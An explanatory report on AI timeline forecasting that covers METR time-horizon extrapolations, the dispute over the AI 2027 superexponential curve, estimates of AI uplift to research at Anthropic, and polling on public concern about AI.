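To get a date, the forecaster picks a horizon long enough to count as the milestone. As with coding uplift, the forecaster then multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left to reach it.

A threshold of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, is 645 times the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, which is about 9.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches the threshold in 37 months, in June 2029. If it doubles every 89 days, the date is August 2028, and if it doubles every seven months, the date is October 2031.

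The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The last column gives the result if the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter.

| Threshold | Doublings | Months at 89 days each | Months at 4 months each | Months at 7 months each | Months if doublings shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (250 hours) | 6.3 | 19 | 25 | 44 | 19 |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 27 | 37 | 65 | 25 |
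| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 32 | 44 | 76 | 27 |
| 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | 37 | 51 | 89 | 29 |

Moving the threshold from one year to three delays the forecast by about six months if the doubling time is four months, and by about eleven if it is seven. That is tolerable, but forecasters' thresholds differ by much more than a factor of three. The first and last rows show the thresholds that two forecasters chose for the model published with *AI 2027*. That model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, which can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply, and is closely related to the Automated Coder. Nikola Jurkovic put the threshold at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland put it at ten years. With a four-month doubling time, that difference moves the forecast by more than two years.

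Lifland set his threshold high to allow for the limits of METR's tests, so it reflects both how hard the job is and how much easier METR's tasks are than real work. A forecaster who distrusts the tasks can raise the threshold until the date looks reasonable, and nobody can check the choice by measurement. As of late 2025, the longest task in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, and the AI Futures Project concedes that extending the suite to the lengths it forecasts would not be practical. The project also requires, as METR does not, that the AI finish as quickly as a typical programmer at the company and use no more than a proportionate share of computing power.

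### A curve that reaches infinity

In the table's last column, the ten-year threshold comes only ten months after the 1.5-month threshold. This is superexponential growth, and *AI 2027* uses a version of it that is easy to derive.

Let the first doubling take T months and let each later one be shorter by a share g. With g at 10%, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The first n doublings together take

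T + T(1 − g) + T(1 − g)² + … = T × [1 − (1 − g)ⁿ] ÷ g

As n grows, (1 − g)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches T/g. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. With T at four months and g at 10%, that time is 40 months. Turned round to give the horizon at time t, the same relation is

H(t) = H₀ ÷ (1 − gt/T)^p, where p = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − g)

H₀ is the starting horizon, and p is about 6.6 when g is 10%. At t = T/g the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up.

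T/g does not depend on the starting horizon, H₀. If that horizon were ten times shorter, at 19 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, exponential growth at four months per doubling would reach the work-year threshold about 13 months later. The superexponential curve would reach it about 4 months later, because the extra doublings happen at the end, when each takes about a month. On that curve, no reduction in the starting horizon can delay the threshold by more than 15 months.

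The date is much more sensitive to g. With T still at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 57 months if g is 7% and after 13 months if g is 30%.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the *AI 2027* forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast's simpler version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave this superexponential curve about 45% of the probability and most of the rest to an exponential one. titotal calculated the curve's predicted horizon for 2030 and got a complex number, −2542 − 11372i, because the curve reaches infinity before then. The forecasters only used the curve up to the arrival of the superhuman coder, but titotal argued that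 such an odd curve needs good evidence and that they had very little.

AI Futures Project conceded one argument outright in its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The forecasters had treated the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as evidence for superexponential growth. titotal showed that it counts against such growth, because if early models waited longer for release, the true intervals between models were longer than the chart suggests, and progress was slower.

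The group kept the curve and now thinks that 45% was too low, for two reasons. The first follows from the definition of a horizon. If an AI beats people at tasks of every length, its success rate never drops below 80%, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must steepen at some point. titotal had called infinite horizons unreasonable, since a literal one would involve a task that takes a person forever. The group answers that the AI only has to do whatever people can do, however long they take.

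That answer is convincing about the definition, but it doesn't help much with the date. It assumes that AI will surpass people at tasks of every length, and it leaves open how late the curve bends. Horizons could grow exponentially past every threshold in the table, with the curve steepening only afterwards. Lifland's best guess is that the bend will show earlier, because he finds a sudden late change implausible.

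The other reason is that long tasks rely on the same skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, and a system that gets better at these gets better at all long tasks. titotal had doubted an earlier form of this argument because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Neither side has measurements. Lifland used his own coding experience to estimate the relative difficulty of various doublings, before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. By those estimates, each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. The group's next model used 8%.

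titotal cited a Reddit user who had cut the initial horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The group replied that it was wrong to change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, a system with a shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time, and the whole curve should shift to the right. In the example above, the first doubling from 19 minutes would then take 5.7 months instead of 4, and the work-year threshold would come almost 17 months later. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it also means that T and H₀ are not separate inputs, so anyone who changes one has to change the other. The group declined to add uncertainty about the starting horizon because it thought this would make little difference.

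titotal also fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential curve with g at 8.4%, and the other sped up more gently and never became infinite. They fitted the past about equally well. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they crossed the two forecasters' thresholds:

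| Story behind the curve | 1.5-month threshold | 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 pace continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's seven-month trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

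The AI Futures Project fully agreed with this part and said the passage would have fit on its own blog. Later measurements have narrowed the choice a little. The horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 is far below the values in the first two rows, at least for public systems, but about three times what the seven-month trend gives from a start of 15 minutes in February 2025.

Those measurements have not settled whether growth is superexponential. From the same start, exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gives 3.1 hours for May 2026. The superexponential curve with the *AI 2027* settings, but without a speed-up from AI research, gives 3.2 hours. For February 2027 the two give 16 and 38 hours, a gap no larger than the error ErnestScribbler found possible in the human times. By November 2028 the exponential curve gives about 600 hours and the superexponential curve gives infinity. The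 data probably won't show which curve is right until much of the time for acting on the forecast has passed.

Some of titotal's objections were about the forecast's code. The forecast assumed that AI would speed up AI research, by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it put the factor for 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. The group traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain, which is the factor minus one, but the code interpolated the factor itself. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past data better, though the group admits that this was partly luck, since nobody had checked the fit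 before publication.

The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, which began with RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research engineering. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal found that the code never used that curve and instead used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. The forecasters said that the write-up listed those dates and the reasons for adjusting them, and titotal withdrew an earlier accusation that these had been left out. The forecasters denied that the write-up had misrepresented the code, but agreed that the text was unclear and that the whole step had little point. They dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

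The group was more apologetic about a graph its members had shared widely. The graph showed METR's data beside a rising curve, with a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. No version of the model had produced the curve. The group later found that even the 15% was wrong, because the code applied it to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. It apologised for the bug but thought titotal overstated the mistake's importance. A typical run of the real model predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so the new results that members had cited as support would have looked even better beside that run.

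titotal also objected that the forecasters had taken the current doubling time, estimated from a few recent systems, and extended it indefinitely. The group called this a point that it had failed to make clear. Its own figures illustrate how shaky such an estimate is. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 26 minutes for GPT-5 in August. Counted from February, that is a doubling time of seven months. Counted from April, when the group published its forecast with 15 minutes as the current value, it is a little over five. (The group's footnote says about four, but it counts 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August.) By December 2025 it had lengthened its median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and the best horizons then went on to double at about the four-month rate until May.

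Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted several corrections, and the group added a few small ones of its own. With Lifland's settings, these changes moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

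## Measures of how much work AI has automated

*AI 2027* started from an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.1. A year and a half later, estimates of roughly the same quantity at one company, Anthropic, ranged from under 2 to 12. Part of this spread is real disagreement about how useful AI is, but much of it arises because people use "automation" to mean four different quantities.

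The share of code written by AI is measured in lines. The automation fraction, f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do without people. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of one worker or a whole company. Adoption is the share of firms that use any AI.

Adoption is the measure least related to the speed of research. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI indicators, reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the deployment of AI agents was still below 10% in most business functions. About 48,000 American job postings listed skills with agents. A firm counts as an adopter whether AI does half its work or very little of it. Forecasters need adoption figures mainly to estimate the later step from automated research to a transformed economy.

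| Quantity | Latest figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of tasks AI does alone | None fully; Claude "leads" 26% of the work of building Anthropic's models (August 2026) | Anthropic, using Claude as the rater |
| Uplift | 1.4x to 2x in the value of technical workers' output (spring 2026) | METR, by survey |
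| Adoption | Agents in single-digit percentages in most business functions (2026) | Stanford |

### From a share of work to a speed-up

Simple models turn f into a speed-up with one line of algebra. Suppose a project takes 100 days of people's time and AI can do a share f of it instantly. People need 100 × (1 − f) days for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

With f at 0.25, the project takes 75 days, which is 1.33 times as fast. It goes twice as fast with f at 0.5 and five times as fast with f at 0.8. The speed-up rises more steeply as the human share shrinks. Raising f from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the speed-up from 1.25 to 1.43, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10.

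In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code its engineers accepted into the company's shared codebase in May. That is a share of the lines Anthropic produces now, whereas f is a share of the work people did before AI, weighted by the time it took them. The figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic works five times as fast, which is what the formula would give for f = 0.8. If engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs, Claude's share is 80% and the company produces five times as many lines, including many that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

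Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa estimates that it is half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If Claude did 80% of that half instantly, f would be 0.4 and the speed-up 1.67. But somebody has to direct Claude and check its code. If this takes a quarter of the time that writing the code used to take, the 100-day project needs 60 days for the work Claude doesn't do and 10 for directing and checking, which lowers the speed-up to 1.43. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out any help that AI gives with the rest of the job.

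### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring f. According to Globaia, Anthropic listed 378 kinds of task involved in building a model, such as planning an experiment or repairing a failed training run. Each month, it rated how much of each task Claude did, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 12% in May and 26% in August.

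Anthropic found no fully automated work, so on a strict reading f is zero and the formula gives no speed-up. If the work that Claude leads counts as automated, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35x. Both calculations leave out the work in which Claude collaborates with people, which is most of the total. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work as either led by Claude or done in collaboration with it. If Claude made the work it leads ten times faster and the collaborative work 1.5 times faster, and did nothing for the last 10%, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8x. Without the collaborative gains it would be 1.3x. A model that uses only f can therefore miss most of the present effect of AI on research.

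Claude rated the tasks, which is a reason to doubt the ratings. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of staff, and they matched exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. This shows that Claude is a consistent rater, but it is weaker evidence for the 26% figure, because one level can be the difference between collaborating and leading. Staff and Claude could also share a bias. Anthropic has asked for outside verification.

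Epoch AI mapped 62 research and engineering tasks and rated AI's role in each, calling the ratings best-guess starting points. According to these ratings, AI already leads in writing code, reviewing code and launching training runs, but only helps people think about what to work on and how to divide up computing power. If people keep making those decisions, that will limit how much research speeds up, no matter how much of the coding AI takes over.

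### Trials and surveys

A forecaster can measure uplift without estimating f, ideally by experiment. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. The developers listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro. The tasks took them 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

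Those models are long out of date, and the developers may have lacked practice with them. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but randomised trials were becoming hard to run. Kwa reports that developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not use such a trial to measure the gain. A trial will understate the gain if it loses the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR also suspects that developers in both trials chose their tasks partly with AI in mind, so it is unclear whether the results describe the work they did before AI or the work they do now.

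Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, while three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x.

The distinction between speed-up and value matters because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. The speed-up on that task is large, but the dashboard may add almost nothing to the project. Value is the better measure for forecasting research progress, though respondents find it harder to estimate.

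METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large gain, although METR considers this evidence weak.

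Surveys inside Anthropic have produced higher numbers, including a median of 4x in a March 2026 poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that Anthropic should state what its leaders believed the real acceleration to be, or leave such surveys out if it thought they were not very informative. METR (2026) similarly criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for having a small sample and coarse answer options, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

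By the autumn, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The early trial is a reason not to take such numbers literally. The direction of change is harder to dismiss, unless staff have also become more prone to exaggerate.

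### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In July, Kwa asked how large the overstatement was, as part of an attempt to estimate uplift from people's output rather than their beliefs.

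The speed-up formula cannot account for an eightfold rise in code. It assumes that code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, so more code is useless without more of everything else. If coding was half the job and became instantaneous, researchers would have twice as much time for the rest and would need only twice as much code. They would need eight times as much only if coding had been seven-eighths of the job. So either much of the new code is worth less than the old, or researchers can use extra code to make up for a shortage of other work.

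Kwa's simplest model allows that kind of substitution:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5, code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. The estimate hardly changed, because the total amount of code is known, so each assumption about substitution implies a particular coding speed. If code substitutes poorly for other work, researchers must be coding about 23 times faster per hour, because they have shifted most of their time to other things and still produce eight times the code. Uplift is then 2.75x. If code substitutes very well, researchers spend 95% of their time coding but do it only 4.2 times faster, and uplift is 3.07x.

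Kwa's estimate falls under more sceptical assumptions about lines of code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range is 2.33x to 2.66x. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Developers in METR's early trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a middle value of 1.83 would lower the uplift at Anthropic to about 2x. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase, because AI was probably already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. His central estimate of the uplift from coding tools alone is about 2.5x.

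His METR colleague Nate Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa concluded too much from a single measurement. Rush suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may be nearly worthless, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest equation would then give an uplift of 1.6x. Rush also questions which people the figure covers. The dispute is mostly about the quality of the code, which only Anthropic could check.

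Even if the figure for researchers is correct, the company as a whole speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up research by 1.77x, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 3.5x. Kwa uses this to reconcile his result with Anthropic's April statement that AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress.

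### Measuring a whole company

By August Anthropic had moved closer to that line. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

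The fullest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR combined about fifteen interviews with internal data on staffing, computing power and AI use. It plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9.

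Much of the acceleration is in models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that anyone looking only at released models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same trend as before. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is a better estimate for the frontier. But 1.4 is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, because their old scores would have been too high. METR does not rule out either explanation. It also warns that the index is weighted towards tasks a computer can check, so progress on messier work may be slower.

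METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project combined the doubling with the 80% to get its figure of 1.7x from AI alone, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8. With 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives 1.3x.

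Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80%, among other evidence. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

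Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the growth of effective compute implies for researchers' labour. If only algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to produce the doubling, and Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates used earlier, 5x a year for compute and 6x for efficiency, are consistent with this, since efficiency would have to grow 2.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so the labour uplift is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes a speed-up of 2 to 3 times and gets an uplift of 4x to 9x, which she raises to perhaps 10x because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

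Cotra notes that METR's estimate is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. METR had considered staff reports before settling on its estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. She thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In November, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

### What an error in uplift does to the date

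The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update extrapolated from current uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its three-number model, described earlier, starts at Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 and ends at 20. This method avoids having to guess how benchmark tasks differ from real ones, because uplift already concerns real work, but current uplift is poorly known.

In this model, uplift minus one doubles every five months, so overstating it by a factor of two makes the date five months too early. The table treats several of the estimates above as if each were the uplift in August 2026.

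| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Months to go | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Lowest median for value in METR's survey | 28 | December 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate for researchers | 18 | February 2028 |
| 8 | Hourly coding speed in Kwa's simplest model | 7 | March 2027 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff's own reports | 4 | December 2026 |

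The dates in the first three rows fall within ten months of one another, so ordinary measurement error is tolerable here. Confusing one kind of uplift with another causes a larger error. Kwa's model yields both the 2.5 and the 8 from the same facts about Anthropic, and using the hourly coding speed in place of researcher uplift moves the date by eleven months. The last row has a further problem if staff exaggerate, because the threshold of 20 would then have to rise as well. The same people would presumably report far more than 20 by the time an Automated Coder arrived.

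The growth rate is at least as uncertain as the starting point. METR's respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Between the first two dates, uplift minus one doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would reach 19, the threshold for the Automated Coder, in August 2028. Between the last two dates it would double only about every 20 months, which would move the Automated Coder to mid-2033. The trial result from early 2025 can't be extrapolated this way, because an uplift of 0.84x makes uplift minus one negative, and doubling a negative number never makes it positive.

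The update's other new anchor is company revenue, which depends on what customers pay, not on how productive people think they are. But customers pay for many things besides research help, and the forecaster still has to decide how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

Larger simulations depend even more on how much AI speeds up work today, because they also use that speed-up to set how fast AI improves itself. According to Globaia's summary, Norman, Landes and Waterman, who write for the publication Scheme, responded to METR's assessment by arguing that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing process does. They expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if one bigger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2x to 1.5x.

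## Public concern as an input

The inputs discussed so far describe AI systems and the companies that build them. Some tools also track how people react to AI, using polls or the number of papers written about it. A model's designer can interpret these reactions in three ways, which lead to different forecast dates.

If people worry more because AI has become more capable, rising concern is a sign of progress and should make the forecast earlier. If concern leads voters to get AI regulated or companies to stop training, it slows progress and should make the forecast later. Concern may also just follow publicity, in which case a rise is hardly evidence about the date.

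Kokotajlo's three-number model puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, 21 months after August 2026. If a poll showed a jump in public concern, one modeller might treat it as a sign of progress and raise the starting uplift from 2 to 2.5, which would move the date to February 2028. Another might expect the concern to lead to regulation that halves the growth rate from February 2027, so the last 15 months would take 30 and the date would move to August 2029. These dates are 18 months apart even though both modellers used the same poll, so a modeller who includes public concern has to specify which effect they mean.

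### What the polls ask

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned in June 2026 and 9% were more excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the series down by age:

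| Survey | All adults more concerned | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise in national concern came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. Pew changed its wording after 2021, but the figure hardly moved between 2021 and 2022, so the wording doesn't explain the jump. Concern has been flat since then. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best AI systems grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 180. If concern can stay flat through growth like that, a flat reading is about as likely when AI is advancing quickly as when it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

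A modeller could find a different trend by choosing a different age group. Concern has risen 13 points since 2023 among adults under 30 but fallen slightly among those 65 and over. The choice of question matters too. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

Concern also depends on what people value and whom they trust. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the public, thought that AI would change the country for the better within two decades. The experts presumably knew more about AI's progress.

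The brake depends on whether people care enough about AI to change their votes. Gallup asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, and fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that it classed as "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives 1% for each of the next two readings. One per cent of a sample that size is about 12 people, so this may not be a real increase. No reading since November 2025 has been above 1%.

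Far more people express concern about AI when a poll mentions it. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC Center poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow", according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. When Emerson pollsters gave voters a list of issues in September, AI regulation ranked just after immigration and gasoline prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. People can sincerely want AI controlled and still not think of it when asked about the country's problems.

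Politicians' staff seem to have judged what matters to voters by the concerns voters raise unprompted. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect this to change. They estimated that 1.15% of Americans would name technology as the top problem at the end of 2025, close to Gallup's December figure of 1%. For January 2028, 96 forecasters on the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* estimate 11.7%. If they are right, AI will soon be about as prominent a concern as immigration was in Gallup's July poll, and a model that left out politics would need revising.

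### A singularity date from a count of papers

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, calculated a date from attention to AI, half as a joke. He took five public series: scores on MMLU (a broad exam for language models), the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour over the past twelve months. To each he fitted a hyperbola:

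x(t) = k ÷ (t_s − t) + c

Here x is the value of the series at time t, k sets the scale, and c sets the starting level. As t approaches the singularity date, t_s, the denominator shrinks to zero and x becomes infinite, as the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* does.

If the yearly counts are 100, 125, 167 and 250 papers and c is zero, dividing 1 by each count gives 0.010, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004. These values fall by 0.002 a year, so they reach zero at t_s, two years after the last count.

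Pedersen first looked for one t_s that would fit all five series best, and found that the best date was always infinitely far off. The reason is visible if t is measured from today and T is the number of years until t_s:

k ÷ (T − t) = (k ÷ T) × (1 + t/T + t²/T² + …)

When T is very large, only the first two terms matter, and they make a straight line. A hyperbola with a very large T can therefore fit any series that rises in a roughly straight line, and the computer returns the latest date in its search range.

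Pedersen then searched each series separately for a date at which the fit was better than at earlier or later ones. Only the count of papers had one, a Tuesday in 2034, which he displays as a countdown with millisecond precision. Removing any of the other four series left the date unchanged, while removing the papers moved it to the edge of the search range. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, he corrected them and reported that the new date was the same to the millisecond.

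Pedersen is being deliberately ironic. He calls the project "unhinged" and concludes that the quantity heading for infinity is "human attention, not machine capability". He doesn't expect infinitely many papers in 2034. He reads t_s as the point by which the present trend has to break, either because interest levels off or because something new happens. He also says the result means little unless excitement among researchers comes before advances in AI rather than after them.

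Even this modest reading may be too strong, because his test detects any upward curve, not just a hyperbola. If the imaginary counts had grown by a steady rate of about 36% a year, they would have been 100, 136, 184 and 250. Some hyperbola with a finite t_s would fit these numbers better than a straight line, because they curve upwards, even though steady percentage growth never reaches infinity. A count of papers also rises when more people work on AI or when "emergent" becomes a fashionable word.

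The contrast with the machines is also doubtful. Pedersen concludes that they are improving at a constant rate, but MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, as he acknowledges. He also put the price series on a logarithmic scale to stop one outlier from dominating it, and a straight line on that scale represents exponential growth. Human attention did not follow a single trend either, since researchers were writing about emergence at an accelerating rate while Pew's measure of public concern stayed level.

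Pedersen is more serious about the effects of attention itself. He cites a finding in Harvard Business Review that companies were cutting jobs because of AI's potential, not its performance. If so, a dashboard that counts layoffs attributed to AI partly measures what managers expect from AI, and anyone who uses it to forecast AI is relying partly on those expectations.

### Public opinion in *AI 2027*

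The *AI 2027* website has what the AI Futures Project calls a "sliding dashboard", a panel of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls through the scenario. For October 2027, the panel shows OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, with a valuation of $8 trillion and yearly revenue of $191 billion.

The scenario's forecasters also predicted public opinion, but they did not use it to derive their dates. For 2025 and 2026 they mainly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, and from 2027 they added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, points to the supporting research, which includes forecasts of compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In the scenario, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and in February 2027 AI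 climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

Public opinion could still affect a later forecast, because the AI Futures Project grades its own predictions and uses the grades as evidence about dates. In August 2026 the project said its biggest predictive error was on public salience, because the survey it was using had shown no progress. It wondered whether it had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's speed, the project expects the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this.

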